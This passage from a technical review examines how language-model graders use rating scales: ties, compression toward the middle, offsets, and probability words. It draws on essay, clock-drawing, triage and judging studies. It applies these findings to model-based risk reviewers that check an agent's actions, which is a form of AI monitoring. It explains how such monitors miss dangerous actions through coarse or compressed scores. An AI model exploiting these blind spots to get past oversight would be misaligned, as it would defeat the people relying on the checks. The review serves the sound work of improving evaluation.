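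The 0–100 scale had 9.1 to 12.4 effective levels by D1, and was equivalent to about 7 to 12 equally used levels depending on the measure and the grader. It has twenty times as many nominal levels as the 1–5 scale, but only about two to three times as many effective ones. For DeepSeek, the ratio of effective levels by D2 was 1.7.

The last column matters most for selection, because software picks at random among answers that tie for the top score. The accept-or-reject format often produces such ties. If a prompt has four answers and each has an even chance of acceptance, the grader will accept exactly one only 25% of the time. The other 75% of the time, either several accepted answers tie or all four are rejected.

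The choice of format explained 97% of the variation in tie rates, and the choice of grader explained 0.4%. Some ties are unavoidable, since a format with two possible replies must produce them in at least half of random pairs. When Gondara and colleagues subtracted these ties, format explained only 54% of the variation, and most of the rest came from particular combinations of grader and format. Developers who switch models therefore can't assume that the new one will use the scale the way the old one did.

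These results also depend on using the single score the model writes. Gondara and colleagues note that averaging the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities as described in the previous section, would make even a yes-or-no verdict nearly continuous.

Asking a model to compare two answers directly can also recover distinctions that its written scores leave out. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 graded answers from 0 to 100. It used only about 20 different numbers, and 66.5% of the pairs tied, which corresponds to a D2 of 1.5. The researchers then asked GPT-5 which answer was better in 3,662 tied pairs where a reference judgment favored one. It chose one in 97.9% of these pairs, and its choices were right 78.5% of the time. GPT-5 could usually tell the answers apart, so much of the tying came from how it used the scale.

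### How a rank correlation can hide ties

Researchers often check a model's scores by comparing their order with a trusted ranking. A common measure is Kendall's tau. Across all pairs of cases, researchers subtract the number the model orders wrongly from the number it orders correctly, then divide the result. The two main versions, tau-a and tau-b, use different divisors.

Suppose the correct order of three answers is a, then b, then c, and a model accepts a and b but rejects c. The model has ordered two pairs correctly, a above c and b above c, and has tied a with b. Tau-a divides the two correct pairs by all three pairs, which gives 2/3, or about 0.67. Tau-b divides by a smaller number when there are ties. Here that number is the square root of 2 × 3, because the model left two pairs untied and the correct ranking left three untied. This gives 2/√6, or about 0.82.

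Software using these verdicts would pick the best answer, a, only half the time, because it would have to choose at random between a and b. Tau-a reflects this by counting the tie as a pair the model failed to order. Tau-b removes most of the penalty for ties, so formats that produce many of them look better than they are.

The same thing happened in the full experiment. The trusted ranking came from scores that GPT-4 had given the same answers. The table shows DeepSeek's results:

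| Format | Tau-b | Tau-a | Prompts where the chosen answer was a best one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | 0.548 | 0.222 | 50.5% |
| 1–5 rating | 0.527 | 0.344 | 58.2% |
| 0–100 score | 0.515 | 0.384 | 60.7% |

Accept-or-reject ranks highest of the three formats on tau-b, but lowest on tau-a and on the share of good choices. Choosing at random would have found a best answer 35.7% of the time.

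How much harm ties in an agent's risk scores do depends on how the system uses the scores. If a person has time to review only the ten riskiest actions of the day and a model that answers only yes or no flags 200, the ten they review will be a random sample of the 200. If the system only blocks actions above one fixed threshold, a yes-or-no answer can be enough, provided the model sets the threshold where the developer wants it. More levels let the developer change the threshold later without rating every action again.

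### Little effect on the trained models

Gondara and colleagues then tested whether the format affected the final trained model. Using DeepSeek's grades, they kept the highest-scoring answer to each prompt and then the top 10%, 25% or 50% of those answers. For comparison, they also selected sets at random or by length. They trained 66 copies of a small model, Qwen3-4B, on these sets and had four other language models judge the copies' answers to 300 new prompts.

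Data selected by grade often beat randomly chosen data. When the researchers kept 50% of the data, three of the grading formats (1–5, 0–100 and comparison with a fixed answer) beat random selection according to all four judges, but no format beat another according to more than one judge. When they kept 10%, on average only 2% of the examples chosen by either of two formats were chosen by both, yet the resulting models were about equally good.

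The formats may still differ. Models trained on accept-or-reject data scored below those trained on 1–5 data in all 12 comparisons, and below those trained on 0–100 data in 11 of 12. These differences were too small to confirm, because the experiment could reliably detect only gaps of at least about 3 to 5 percentage points in the win rate.

The result also gives little reassurance about risk scores. A training set contains hundreds or thousands of examples, so it hardly matters if a random choice between tied answers sometimes picks the second best. When an agent is about to delete a database, there are no other examples to make up for a wrong decision.

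### From two levels to nearly five

Some models use a scale even less fully than these graders did. For *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) had 26 language models and three human examiners grade the same 15 essays from a mock Thai bar exam. Scores ran from 0 to 10 in half-point steps, giving 21 nominal levels. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave nine essays 3.5 and the other six 7.5, for a D2 of about 1.9. One of the human examiners put 13 of the 15 essays between those two scores. Given the same instructions, Claude 4.6 Opus used six different scores, for a D2 of about 4.8. These figures are rough because there were only 15 essays.

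Haiku's written explanations were coherent legal analyses, so Akarajaradwong and colleagues describe the problem as a collapse of the scale, not of the reasoning. The odd choice of numbers may come from the grading rules, which required graders to place each essay in a category and then choose a score from that category's range. The midpoints of two of the ranges, 2–5 and 7–8, are 3.5 and 7.5. When Haiku graded all 150 essays from the exam, it also gave a few scores of 1.5 and 5.5, the midpoints of the ranges 1–2 and 5–6. It may have chosen a category each time and then written the midpoint of its range. If so, instructions that define "medium" risk as 40 to 60 might produce mostly scores of 50.

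Medical harm ratings are closer to an agent's risk scores. In *No-Harm-Jury*, Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa (2026) had five models rate 2,849 AI-written answers to medical questions. Each model scored every answer from 0 to 1 on each of seven kinds of harm, such as misinformation and loss of privacy. The D1 column below shows the effective levels calculated from the published entropies.

| Model | Different scores used | Entropy in bits | Effective levels (D1) | Share of the three commonest scores |
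|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-27B | 12 | 2.254 | 4.8 | 81.0% |
| Nemotron-30B | 28 | 2.245 | 4.7 | 84.5% |
| Ministral-14B | 12 | 1.609 | 3.1 | 94.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 7 | 1.543 | 2.9 | 94.0% |
| OLMo-32B | 7 | 1.156 | 2.2 | 98.5% |

Nemotron used more than twice as many different scores as Gemma, but the two models had almost the same number of effective levels.

Not all of this coarseness comes from how the models use the scale. Most of the medical answers were fairly harmless, and the models' average scores were between 0.07 and 0.16, so many identical low scores may have been correct. The instructions also divided the scale into four described bands, from "optimal" to "harmful", which may have encouraged the models to use only a few values. Risk ratings for agents also often involve mostly harmless cases and scales with described bands.

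Older models are similarly coarse when they rate their confidence. In *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues*, Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense (2026) asked Aya23 and Llama3-70B to rate their confidence in each word of a translation on a scale from 0 to 1. Every reply was a multiple of 0.1, so the models used at most 11 levels. For Aya23, 96.8% of the replies were multiples of 0.2.

Models use short scales more fully. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) had 25 models rate the coherence of 250 summaries from 1 to 5. Thirteen models used all five ratings and the other twelve used four. Claude Haiku 4.5 was one of the 25, so its use of only two scores on the bar exam doesn't extend to every task. The ratings were still uneven, with entropies corresponding to a D1 of about 2.0 for the least varied model, 3.4 for the median and 4.2 for the most varied.

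How much of a scale a model uses can also depend on its model family. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), models graded solutions to research-level math problems from 1 to 10. OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models spread their scores over the range, whereas Alibaba's Qwen models mostly gave scores near 10, which made it harder to tell the solutions apart.

### Resolution and validity

Effective levels measure resolution, which is how finely the scores divide the cases, but not validity, which is whether those divisions correspond to real differences. A program that wrote a random number from 0 to 100 for each action would have about 101 effective levels and almost no ties, but its AUROC would be only about 0.5. A reviewer that answers only "safe" or "dangerous" and is always right has an AUROC of 1, even though its D2 is only about 1.02 if one action in a hundred is dangerous.

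The tournament in Gondara and colleagues' experiment behaved much like the random program. It had the most effective levels of any format, but for DeepSeek and Qwen its scores had the weakest overall correlation with GPT-4's, and for Nemotron the correlation was only 0.06. One reason was that the graders favored answers by position. The answer listed first always appeared first in its comparisons, and Nemotron chose it as the winner in 67.5% of the prompts with four answers, where chance would give 25%. DeepSeek instead favored the last answer, choosing it in 44.6%. Many of the fine differences between tournament scores therefore reflected the order in which the answers were listed.

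Scores that aren't multiples of 5 don't necessarily reflect careful judgment either. On the 0–100 scale, about a quarter of Nemotron's scores were of this kind, compared with 4.1% of Qwen's and 0.4% of DeepSeek's, yet Nemotron agreed least with GPT-4. Some of the scale's extra resolution was still useful, since all three graders found a best answer more often with 0–100 scores than with 1–5 ratings, by 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points. GPT-4's scores may also contain errors. A later section compares scales of different lengths.

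In the medical study, OLMo, the coarsest model, seemed to separate more harmful answers from less harmful ones better than Nemotron, a finer model. OLMo's average score was 2.26 times as high for answers classed as critical as for those classed as low in harm, compared with 1.69 times for Nemotron. But no doctors had labeled the answers. An answer counted as critical if the median of the five models' scores reached 0.4 for any kind of harm, and OLMo's score matched the median 69.1% of the time, compared with 49.8% for Nemotron. The test therefore favored models that agreed with the median, and it can't show which of the two recognized harm better.

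A finer scale can also pick up noise. Bellibatlu and colleagues reworded their request for a coherence rating without changing its meaning. The models then gave the same rating 18.1 percentage points less often than when the researchers repeated the request word for word. Merging the ratings into two groups, 1–3 and 4–5, shrank the gap to 7.4 points, so some of the distinctions on the five-point scale depended on the wording of the request. The merged ratings look more stable partly because they hide small shifts, such as a move from 5 to 4.

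## Compression toward the middle of the scale

Compression means that scores rise too slowly with the true level, so low cases score too high and high cases score too low. A straight line describes it:

average score = a + b × true level

The slope, b, is how many points the average score rises when the true level rises by one. A rater with no systematic error has a = 0 and b = 1. A rater that compresses the scale has a slope below 1.

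Suppose a model's average risk score is a + b × true risk, with a = 25 and b = 0.5. An action with a true risk of 90 then scores 70 on average, and one with a true risk of 10 scores 30. Only an action with a true risk of 50, the midpoint, gets the right score on average. The table compares compression with two patterns that can look similar.

| Pattern | a | b | True risk of 10 | True risk of 50 | True risk of 90 |
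|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No systematic error | 0 | 1 | 10 | 50 | 90 |
| Compression toward the middle | 25 | 0.5 | 30 | 50 | 70 |
| Severity offset of −20 | −20 | 1 | 0 (the scale stops there) | 30 | 70 |
| Piling up near the top | 80 | 0.2 | 82 | 90 | 98 |

A severity offset moves every score by the same amount, so the slope b stays at 1. When scores cluster near the top of the scale, b is below 1, as it is with compression toward the middle, but the line meets the correct score at 100 instead of 50.

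If an action with a true risk of 90 gets a score of 70, the cause could be compression or an offset that lowers every score. Checking low-risk actions distinguishes the two, because compression raises their scores and the offset lowers them.

As long as b is above zero, compression keeps the average scores in the right order, but it can push the scores of dangerous actions below a fixed threshold. Measuring b requires the true levels, but researchers usually use people's scores instead. The studies below used ratings of drawings, essays and medical cases, not of agents' actions.

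### Clock drawings scored from 0 to 5

Clinicians screen for dementia by asking patients to draw a clock that shows ten past eleven. In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) had language models that accept images score such drawings from 0 (not recognizable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). They used 597 drawings from a long-running US study of older people, with 97 that humans had scored 0 and 100 at each of the other scores. This balance matters because a rater that always guessed the middle would look accurate on a set of mostly middling drawings.

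GPT-5 gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings that humans had scored 0. Of the 100 drawings that humans had scored 5, it gave 60 a 4 and only 22 a 5. Its average score rose by at most 3.3 points from the worst drawings to the best, while the human scores rose by 5. The compression was stronger in Gemini 2.5 Pro, which gave a 5 to only 3 of those 100 drawings. The same pattern appeared in 386 drawings from Thai patients.

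Zhang and colleagues then added to the prompt 30 drawings with their correct scores, five for each level. Separately, they removed the medical wording, in case words such as "neuropsychology" were making the model's scoring cautious. The table shows GPT-5's results.

| Prompt | True 0s rated 0 | True 5s rated 5 | Average error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 35% | 22% | 0.67 |
| With 30 scored examples | 41% | 52% | 0.56 |
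| Without medical wording | 37% | 5% | 0.82 |

The examples helped a lot at the top of the scale and little at the bottom. Plainer wording made results at the top much worse, which counts against the idea that medical language causes the compression. However, the plainer prompt also included the time the clock should show, which the original prompt left out, so GPT-5 may have graded the hands more strictly.

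Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models have a built-in tendency to avoid extreme scores. They point out that GPT-5 was able to use the top score, since it gave a 5 to 26 drawings that humans had scored 4. But it gave a 5 to only 22 of the drawings that humans had scored 5. Compression alone keeps cases in order, so a model that recognized the better drawings should have given them more 5s. GPT-5 apparently couldn't tell the 4s from the 5s, or disagreed with the human scorers about which were which, and that is an error of judgment rather than of scale use.

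Scores at the bottom of the scale are better evidence of a habit in how GPT-5 uses the scale. It gave a 0 to about a third of the drawings whose true score was 0, and to only two of those whose true score was 1. It distinguished the two levels to some extent, but it seems to have used 0 only for the very worst drawings.

### Inward errors without a habit

Errors at the ends of a scale can only move scores toward the middle. Suppose a rater is right 70% of the time, one point too high 15% of the time and one point too low 15% of the time. For drawings that deserve a 3, the errors cancel and the average is 3. For drawings that deserve a 5, the rater can't give a 6, so only the low errors remain and the average is 4.85. The scores look slightly compressed even though the rater has no tendency to avoid extremes.

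The limits of the scale explain the direction of the errors but not how common they are. This rater gets about 30% of the 3s wrong but only 15% of the 5s, because the half of its errors that would land above 5 are recorded as correct 5s. GPT-5, by contrast, missed 65% of the true 0s and 78% of the true 5s, and its errors were smaller in the middle.

Noise in the human scores also produces apparent compression. Some essays get a very high score because they are excellent, and others because the person grading them was generous. The essays with the highest human scores are therefore a little worse, on average, than those scores suggest, and a perfect judge would score them lower. If the human errors are random, the slope that researchers observe is

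observed slope = b × reliability

where reliability is the share of the variation in human scores that reflects real differences. With an average score of 50 and a reliability of 0.7, essays that people scored at 90 have an average true quality of 50 + 0.7 × 40 = 78. A judge with a b of exactly 1 would give them 78 and appear to mark them down by 12 points.

When researchers sort the cases by the model's scores instead, the human scores can look compressed. In *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025), people and a language model rated how biased some answers were. People gave higher scores than the model to answers it rated low, and slightly lower scores to answers it rated high. When both sets of scores are noisy, the set not used for sorting tends to look compressed.

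A model may also give middling scores because it is unsure. If a database is equally likely to be live, with a risk of 95, or a test copy, with a risk of 5, then the average of 50 is a reasonable score. Many such cases would produce many scores near the middle of the scale.

In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Synthetic Participants in Video-Based Studies* (2026), models predicted how viewers would rate videos. Qwen's predictions clustered near the midpoint, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 0.82, compared with 1.43 for the viewers' ratings. Uncertainty may explain part of this clustering, because the correlation between Qwen's predictions and the real ratings was only 0.24, and a forecaster who knows so little makes smaller errors by staying near the average. Gemini's predictions had a correlation of 0.38, and their main fault was that they were too low, averaging 2.66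 compared with 3.51 for the viewers' ratings.

### A trained image model as a control

The clock study partly controls for the ends of the scale and for noise in the human scores by comparing GPT-5 with image models that are not language models. Zhang and colleagues trained these models on drawings that people had scored, then tested them on the same 597 drawings as GPT-5. The best image model made errors toward the middle of the scale on 25.6% of the drawings, about three quarters of GPT-5's rate of 34.0%.

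The two models' slopes were even closer. GPT-5's was 0.049 lower (95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.096), a difference of about a quarter of a point across the whole scale. From one end of the scale to the other, GPT-5's average rose by at least 1.7 points less than the human scores did, so most of that shortfall probably comes from causes that affected both models.

The image model is an imperfect control for two reasons, which bias the comparison in opposite directions. It learned from thousands of drawings how strictly these human scorers used 0 and 5, whereas GPT-5 had only a short description of each level. Some of GPT-5's extra errors may come from this difference, which would explain why scored examples helped so much at the top of the scale. But models trained to reduce their errors often predict scores near the middle when the correct score is uncertain. If the image model did this,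 the comparison understates GPT-5's compression.

### Essays scored from 0 to 1000

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve language models grade 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, on a scale from 0 to 1000. Each model graded every essay three times. On average, the models scored the weakest fifth of essays 62 points above the human score and the strongest fifth 216 points below it. Sunkavalli registered the study's main hypotheses before collecting data, but this breakdown by quality was exploratory.

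The two figures are so unequal because the models scored the essays about 88 points below the human scores on average. With that offset removed, the models' scores were 150 points above the human scores for the weakest essays and 128 points below for the strongest, which is close to symmetric.

Sunkavalli warns that noise in the human scores inflates these figures. The human scores had a standard deviation of about 180 points, which puts the weakest and strongest fifths of the essays about 500 points apart. The models' scores rose by 278 points less than that, so the observed slope was about 0.45. In a second collection of essays, in English, the scores of pairs of trained human raters had correlations of 0.62 to 0.77, which estimate the reliability of one rater's scores. If the Brazilian scores were equally reliable, a rough correction for noise would put the true slope, b, at about 0.6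 to 0.7. But the Brazilian scores came from websites where students submit practice essays, and nobody has published their reliability, so b could be closer to 1.

The English essays allow a better test because two people scored each one independently. Sunkavalli sorted the essays by the first person's score and compared eleven models' scores with the second person's. The second person's errors were unrelated to the sorting, so they averaged out. As a check, Sunkavalli repeated the calculation using the first person's scores in place of a model's.

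| Essay set | Models' average offset, as a share of the scale's range | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | −24% | Compression in all 11 models |
| Set 2 | −14% | No compression |
| Set 7 | −31% | Compression in all 11 models |
| Set 8 | −8% | The reverse of compression |

On sets 1 and 7, the check with the human rater gave slopes in the opposite direction, so noise in the human scores doesn't explain the compression there. The lower limit of the scale might explain it. A harsh grader who takes the same number of points off every essay can't take the full amount off the weakest ones, so the scores look compressed. The models were harshest on the two sets that showed compression. Four sets are too few to tell whether this is the cause, but they do show that a model can compress one set of cases and stretch another.

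The offsets are better established. On the Brazilian essays, they ranged from 30 points above the human scores for Llama 3.3 to 189 points below for Claude Sonnet 4.6, a spread of 219 points. On the English essays, the two trained people differed by no more than 1% of the range on any set. The models' correlations with the human scores on the Brazilian essays were all between 0.47 and 0.56 and did not reveal these differences. Offsets also change between model versions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5 did. A similar shift in a risk reviewer could change which commands run, even if the developer kept the same threshold.

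Correcting the offset helped more than correcting the spread. Sunkavalli used 100 human-scored essays to adjust each model's scores, then tested the adjustments on other essays. Removing the average offset cut the typical error from 191 points to 160. Also matching the spread of the human scores cut it to 154, but this further gain was too small to confirm.

### Medical triage

Triage resembles an agent's risk check more than essay grading does, because each triage level leads to a different action. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's consumer health tool on 60 short case descriptions. Each had 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race or a relative's reassurance. The tool had to choose one of four urgency levels. The table covers the 30 cases with a single correct level.

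| Correct level | Cases | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 8 | 64.8%, all too urgent |
| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 7.0% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 23.1% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 4 | 51.6%, all not urgent enough |

Ramaswamy and colleagues attribute this pattern to central-tendency bias, another name for compression toward the middle. They note that errors at the ends of the scale could only go toward the middle. As in the clock study, this limit doesn't explain why errors were so much more common at the ends.

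The content of the cases explains much of the compression. When the home-care cases included test results, the share of answers that were too urgent fell from 95.3% to 34.4%. For a patient with a sore throat, the tool recommended a doctor in 13 of 16 versions without test results, but in none of the versions with a negative test for strep, a bacterial infection. The tool probably recommended a doctor because only a test could rule out an infection, not because it avoids the lowest level in every case.

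The four emergency cases covered only two conditions, asthma and a dangerous complication of diabetes, and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In some of the asthma cases, the tool noted a warning sign in the blood results and then explained it away, which suggests that it misjudged the danger. It made no such errors in 128 answers about textbook emergencies such as stroke and severe allergic reactions, so it didn't avoid the top level when it recognized an emergency. In the journal's *Peer Review File*, a reviewer objected that the answers hardly varied between versions of the same case, so the study amounted to far fewer than 960 separate tests.

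In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested six other models on one version of each of the 60 cases. With the original prompt, the models rated the emergencies too low in 17% of answers, and every error was on the asthma case without test results. When the researchers rewrote the cases in a patient's words and let the models answer freely, the figure rose to 50%. But in all of those errors the model recommended same-day care, which the graders recorded as "within 24–48 hours" because the scale had no level for "today". Compression can therefore arise when graders convert a model's answer into a level.

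Another of their experiments found the opposite effect. Given an asthma case and a choice of four letters, GPT-5.2 chose the emergency level in 4 of 25 attempts, Gemini 3 Flash in 6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none. When they answered the same case in their own words, all three recommended emergency care every time. This is the clearest sign in these triage studies that models can describe a case as more serious than the label they choose for it, but it isn't proof, because each format produces a new answer and may also change the assessment. Two Claude models chose the emergency level every time in both formats.

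Other triage tests do not show a general pull toward the middle:

- In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, which used questions from patients with breathing problems, ChatGPT-5.5 gave advice that was not urgent enough in 4.7% of answers and too urgent in 5.3%. For Grok 4.1, the figures were 13.3% and 7.3%.
- In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, six models recognized emergencies well but often confused cases for home observation with cases for a routine appointment.
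- Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026), in *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, compared seven models with physicians on 39,375 real cases from a Greek hospital. On average, every model rated the cases as more urgent than the physicians did. An offset would produce this result, but so would compression if most of the patients had mild problems.

People also make errors toward the middle of a scale. *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* compared nurses' ratings with a physician's on a five-level scale. The physician put 129 children at the most urgent level that occurred in the study, and nurses rated 81 of them as less urgent. Of the 572 children the physician put at the least urgent level, nurses rated 279 as more urgent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that language models may have learned to avoid extremes from the people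 whose preferences guided their training, but they didn't test this.

### Scores near the top and other exceptions

Many models favor the top of the scale when they grade text, as models also do when they rate their own confidence. Girrbach, Su and colleagues found in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) that ratings of single answers bunched near the top and often tied. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), one model preferred a score of 4 on a five-point scale, and changing the order of the score descriptions had little effect on its overall pattern. A score of 4 is above the center of that scale, although Zhang and colleagues cite this work as evidence that models compress scores toward the center.

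Scores near the top of the scale can still be informative. The largest Qwen model in *Judging What We Cannot Solve* mostly gave scores near 10. Its AUROC for separating correct math solutions from wrong ones was still 0.69, compared with 0.71 and 0.69 for the two GPT-OSS models. Each model graded every solution 64 times, and averaging many scores can reveal small differences that a single score hides. A risk reviewer that rates each command once would not have this advantage.

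A reviewer with the same upward lean would rate harmless commands too high, and one that compresses toward the middle would do that and also rate dangerous commands too low. Models that grade answers may lean upward because most of the answers they see are decent, or because they have learned to be encouraging. Neither reason would clearly raise risk scores, so these studies are weak evidence of which end of a risk scale a model would favor.

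No single straight line relates models' ratings of moral wrongness to people's. In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), models rated short descriptions of bad behavior that people had also rated. The models were harsher than people on harm, unfairness and restrictions of liberty, but milder on disloyalty, disrespect for authority and acts that people find degrading. These are disagreements about the cases themselves, and no adjustment of a and b would remove them. Most of the models also gave breaches of ordinary social norms an average score of about zero, so they did not avoid the bottom of the scale.

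*Outraged AI* (2025) found a sharper departure from a straight line, though it measured choices to punish rather than ratings. People and models could pay to punish someone who had divided 30 units of money unfairly. People punished more often as the division became more unequal, but the models overreacted to slight unfairness. The models' rate of punishment jumped between an equal split and one of 16 to 14, then stayed about the same up to 20 to 10. A risk reviewer with a similar response might rate every deletion as high risk, whether the agent was deleting a build folder or a production database.

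### Reasoning before the score

Asking a model to explain its reasoning before it gives a score can narrow the spread of its judgments. "Spread" can mean either how much the possible scores for a single case vary or the range of final scores across many cases, and compression concerns the latter.

Wang and colleagues measured how widely a model's possible scores for a single answer spread on a scale from 1 to 9. The standard deviation of GPT-4o's scores averaged about 0.8 points without written reasoning and 0.3 points with it. For Llama-3.1-8B, reasoning reduced the standard deviation from 0.8 to 0.5. They suggest that the model follows one line of reasoning and its scores then no longer reflect its initial uncertainty. When they used the average of the possible scores to choose the better of two answers, reasoning lowered Llama's accuracy from 79.3% to 72.7% but changed GPT-4o's by less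 than a percentage point.

This narrowing is different from compression. For example, a model's scores could settle on 2 for one command and 9 for another, so that each command's scores vary less but the two commands stay far apart on the scale.

In the study of video ratings, written reasoning widened the range of scores across cases. Both reasoning and scored examples reduced the clustering near the midpoint, but neither removed it. Reasoning also pushed scores further below the viewers' average in both models.

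Reasoning might therefore also reduce compression in the clock and essay studies, but neither study tested this. The clock study's prompt included an instruction not to explain the scores, and the essay study limited each reply to 100 tokens (short pieces of text), which left no room for a full analysis.

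## What number a probability word stands for

A reviewer model often puts part of its judgment in words, for example that a command is "unlikely" to touch the production database. A person who takes "unlikely" to mean 10% may let the command run, while one who takes it to mean 30% may stop it. Researchers have been attaching numbers to words for likelihood for decades. These words are easier to study than labels such as "low risk", which also express how bad the harm would be.

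### How people read probability words

In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Sherman Kent of the CIA describes an officer briefing colleagues on aerial photographs of a new airfield. The officer says the longest runway is 10,000 feet, the airfield is "almost certainly" military, and it is "possible" that its owners will make it a strategic base. The listeners can check the runway in the photographs, but each has to decide alone how likely "possible" is. Kent wanted analysts to use a few such phrases consistently and tie them to numbers, but according to an editor's note in a later reprint, the effort to quantify them did not prevail. Another CIA article, Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, reports a survey that found general agreement on "probable" and some of its equivalents, but much disagreement about other expressions.

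Averages over many people are more stable than individual readings. *Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions* (Mosteller and Youtz, 1990) collected the average readings of 52 expressions from 20 studies, whose participants included students, physicians and science writers. For most expressions, the averages differed only modestly between studies, even though the questions and contexts varied. "Possible" was an exception. Some people take it to mean barely conceivable, with a probability near zero, and others take it to mean about as likely as not. The average for such a word may match few people's reading of it.

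The order of the words is also more stable than the numbers people give them. In *How Medical Professionals Evaluate Expressions of Probability*, Kong, Barnett and Mosteller asked physicians, medical students and other professionals to put numbers on verbal descriptions of a symptom's likelihood. The three groups gave almost the same median numbers. The researchers could compare their averages for seven of the expressions with those from an earlier study, and the order was the same but the numbers differed.

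Individuals vary much more than groups do. In a later experiment, reported in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) asked 94 people to choose a number for each of 14 expressions, in steps of 5 from 0 to 100. On average, only about 28% of the answers for an expression matched the most common one, and a typical person's numbers were about 9 points from the group's average.

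Official definitions can reduce the confusion if they follow the way people already use the words. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017) worked out which range of numbers for each phrase would give the most agreement between writers and readers, in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*. They found these definitions more effective than the ones in Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reports.

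### The same words read by 19 models

Early language models handled these words poorly. *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability* (Sileo and Moens, 2022) tested two small models on pairs of sentences that differed only in the probability word, such as "certain" or "unlikely". GPT-2 rated the correct sentence as more plausible 46% of the time and RoBERTa 53%, where guessing would give 50%. Two human researchers averaged about 90%.

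Newer models do far better. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) tested 19 models, ranging from small open ones to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on eleven expressions from "impossible" to "certain". Each model rated each expression with a whole number from 0 to 100, ten times giving only the number and ten times also explaining its choice in a few sentences. The prompt defined 0, 50 and 100 because some models had read the scale backward in early trials.

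The models ranked the words in the same order as people do, and their averages for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain" were almost exactly 0, 50 and 100. They gave most of the other words higher probabilities than the people in Mosteller and Youtz's studies did. The difference was largest for "possible", which averaged about 51 for the models and 37 for people.

For other words, we can calculate the size of the shift from pairs of opposites. If a rater places "likely" as far above 50 as "unlikely" is below it, the two numbers add up to 100. The table gives the sums without an explanation.

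| Pair | Sum for people | Sum for models | Models' average excess per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible and certain | 98 | 99.9 | 1.0 |
| Very unlikely and very likely | 93 | 95.7 | 1.4 |
| Improbable and probable | 84 | 91.3 | 3.6 |
| Unlikely and likely | 85 | 95.7 | 5.4 |

Averaged over all 19 models, the numbers for "likely" and "unlikely" were each about 5 points higher than people's. This gap is smaller than the 9 points by which a typical person in Belem and colleagues' experiment differed from the group. The shift also brings the models' numbers for the two words closer to adding up to 100% than people's are. Some of the smaller models, such as Qwen-14B and Llama3-8B, were much further from the human figures than the average.

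The gap for "possible" depends heavily on which human benchmark is used. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, combined several psychological studies into a table of 115 expressions, where the human average for "possible" is 46. The models' 51 is only 5 points above that. The two benchmarks agree much better on "likely" and "unlikely", whose values add up to about 85 in both. Petridis and colleagues also note that their human figures are decades old and that people may use the words differently now.

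The models may exaggerate negative words such as "unlikely" and "improbable" more than positive ones. When models gave only a number, the extra shift averaged 2.1 points, which is borderline statistically significant, and the median model's was 0.9. When they also explained their answers, the shift was not significant. Petridis and colleagues call the difference suggestive in their results, although their abstract presents the upward bias for negative words as an established finding. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues found in *Verbal probabilities* that people have trouble with negative words too, interpreting them less in line with official guidelines than positive ones.

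Asking for an explanation made most models' numbers more consistent across attempts, but it did not remove the upward shift, and it increased the differences between models. It also caused some strange errors. GPT-5.4-nano sometimes rated "impossible" as 50, explaining that it had no context, and at least once rated it as 90. In several attempts, GPT-OSS-20B instead estimated how likely the prompt's text was to occur in ordinary writing, which once led it to rate "almost certain" as 1.

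Asking for explanations made several of the strongest models less consistent about "possible". Petridis and colleagues suggest that explaining brings out the word's different meanings, though they did not test whether the models' numbers fall into two groups, as people's do. They describe the explanation as coming before the answer, but the format they requested put the number first. A model that followed that order wrote its number before explaining it, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of reasoning before giving a score.

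### From a number to a word and back

When a model writes "unlikely", the reader needs to know what number the model would have given instead. Petridis and colleagues warn that people will underestimate the probability a model has in mind, because the model takes the same word to mean a higher probability than they do. This warning depends on the model using the same scale to write probability words as it does to read them.

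The researchers tested that assumption with a round trip. A model received a number, such as 23, and replied with a word or short phrase describing it. In a separate request, the model received its own phrase and replied with a number. If it wrote "unlikely" for 23 and then rated "unlikely" as 20, its error was 3 points. The researchers drew 30 random numbers for each model, 26 of them distinct, and made the round trip five times for each number.

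If the first number is chosen at random from 0 to 100, a model that ignores it and always answers 50 will be off by 25 on average, so a useful model should have a smaller average error than that. Random answers are too easy a standard, because two unrelated random numbers in that range differ by 33.3 on average.

Some error is also unavoidable, because a model has only so many phrases. Suppose its phrases lead back to only five numbers: 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. Each must cover a stretch of the scale 20 points wide, and the average distance from the middle of such a stretch is a quarter of its width, or 5 points. With k evenly spaced numbers, the smallest possible average error is

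(100 / k) / 4 = 25 / k

The table shows ten of the 19 models.

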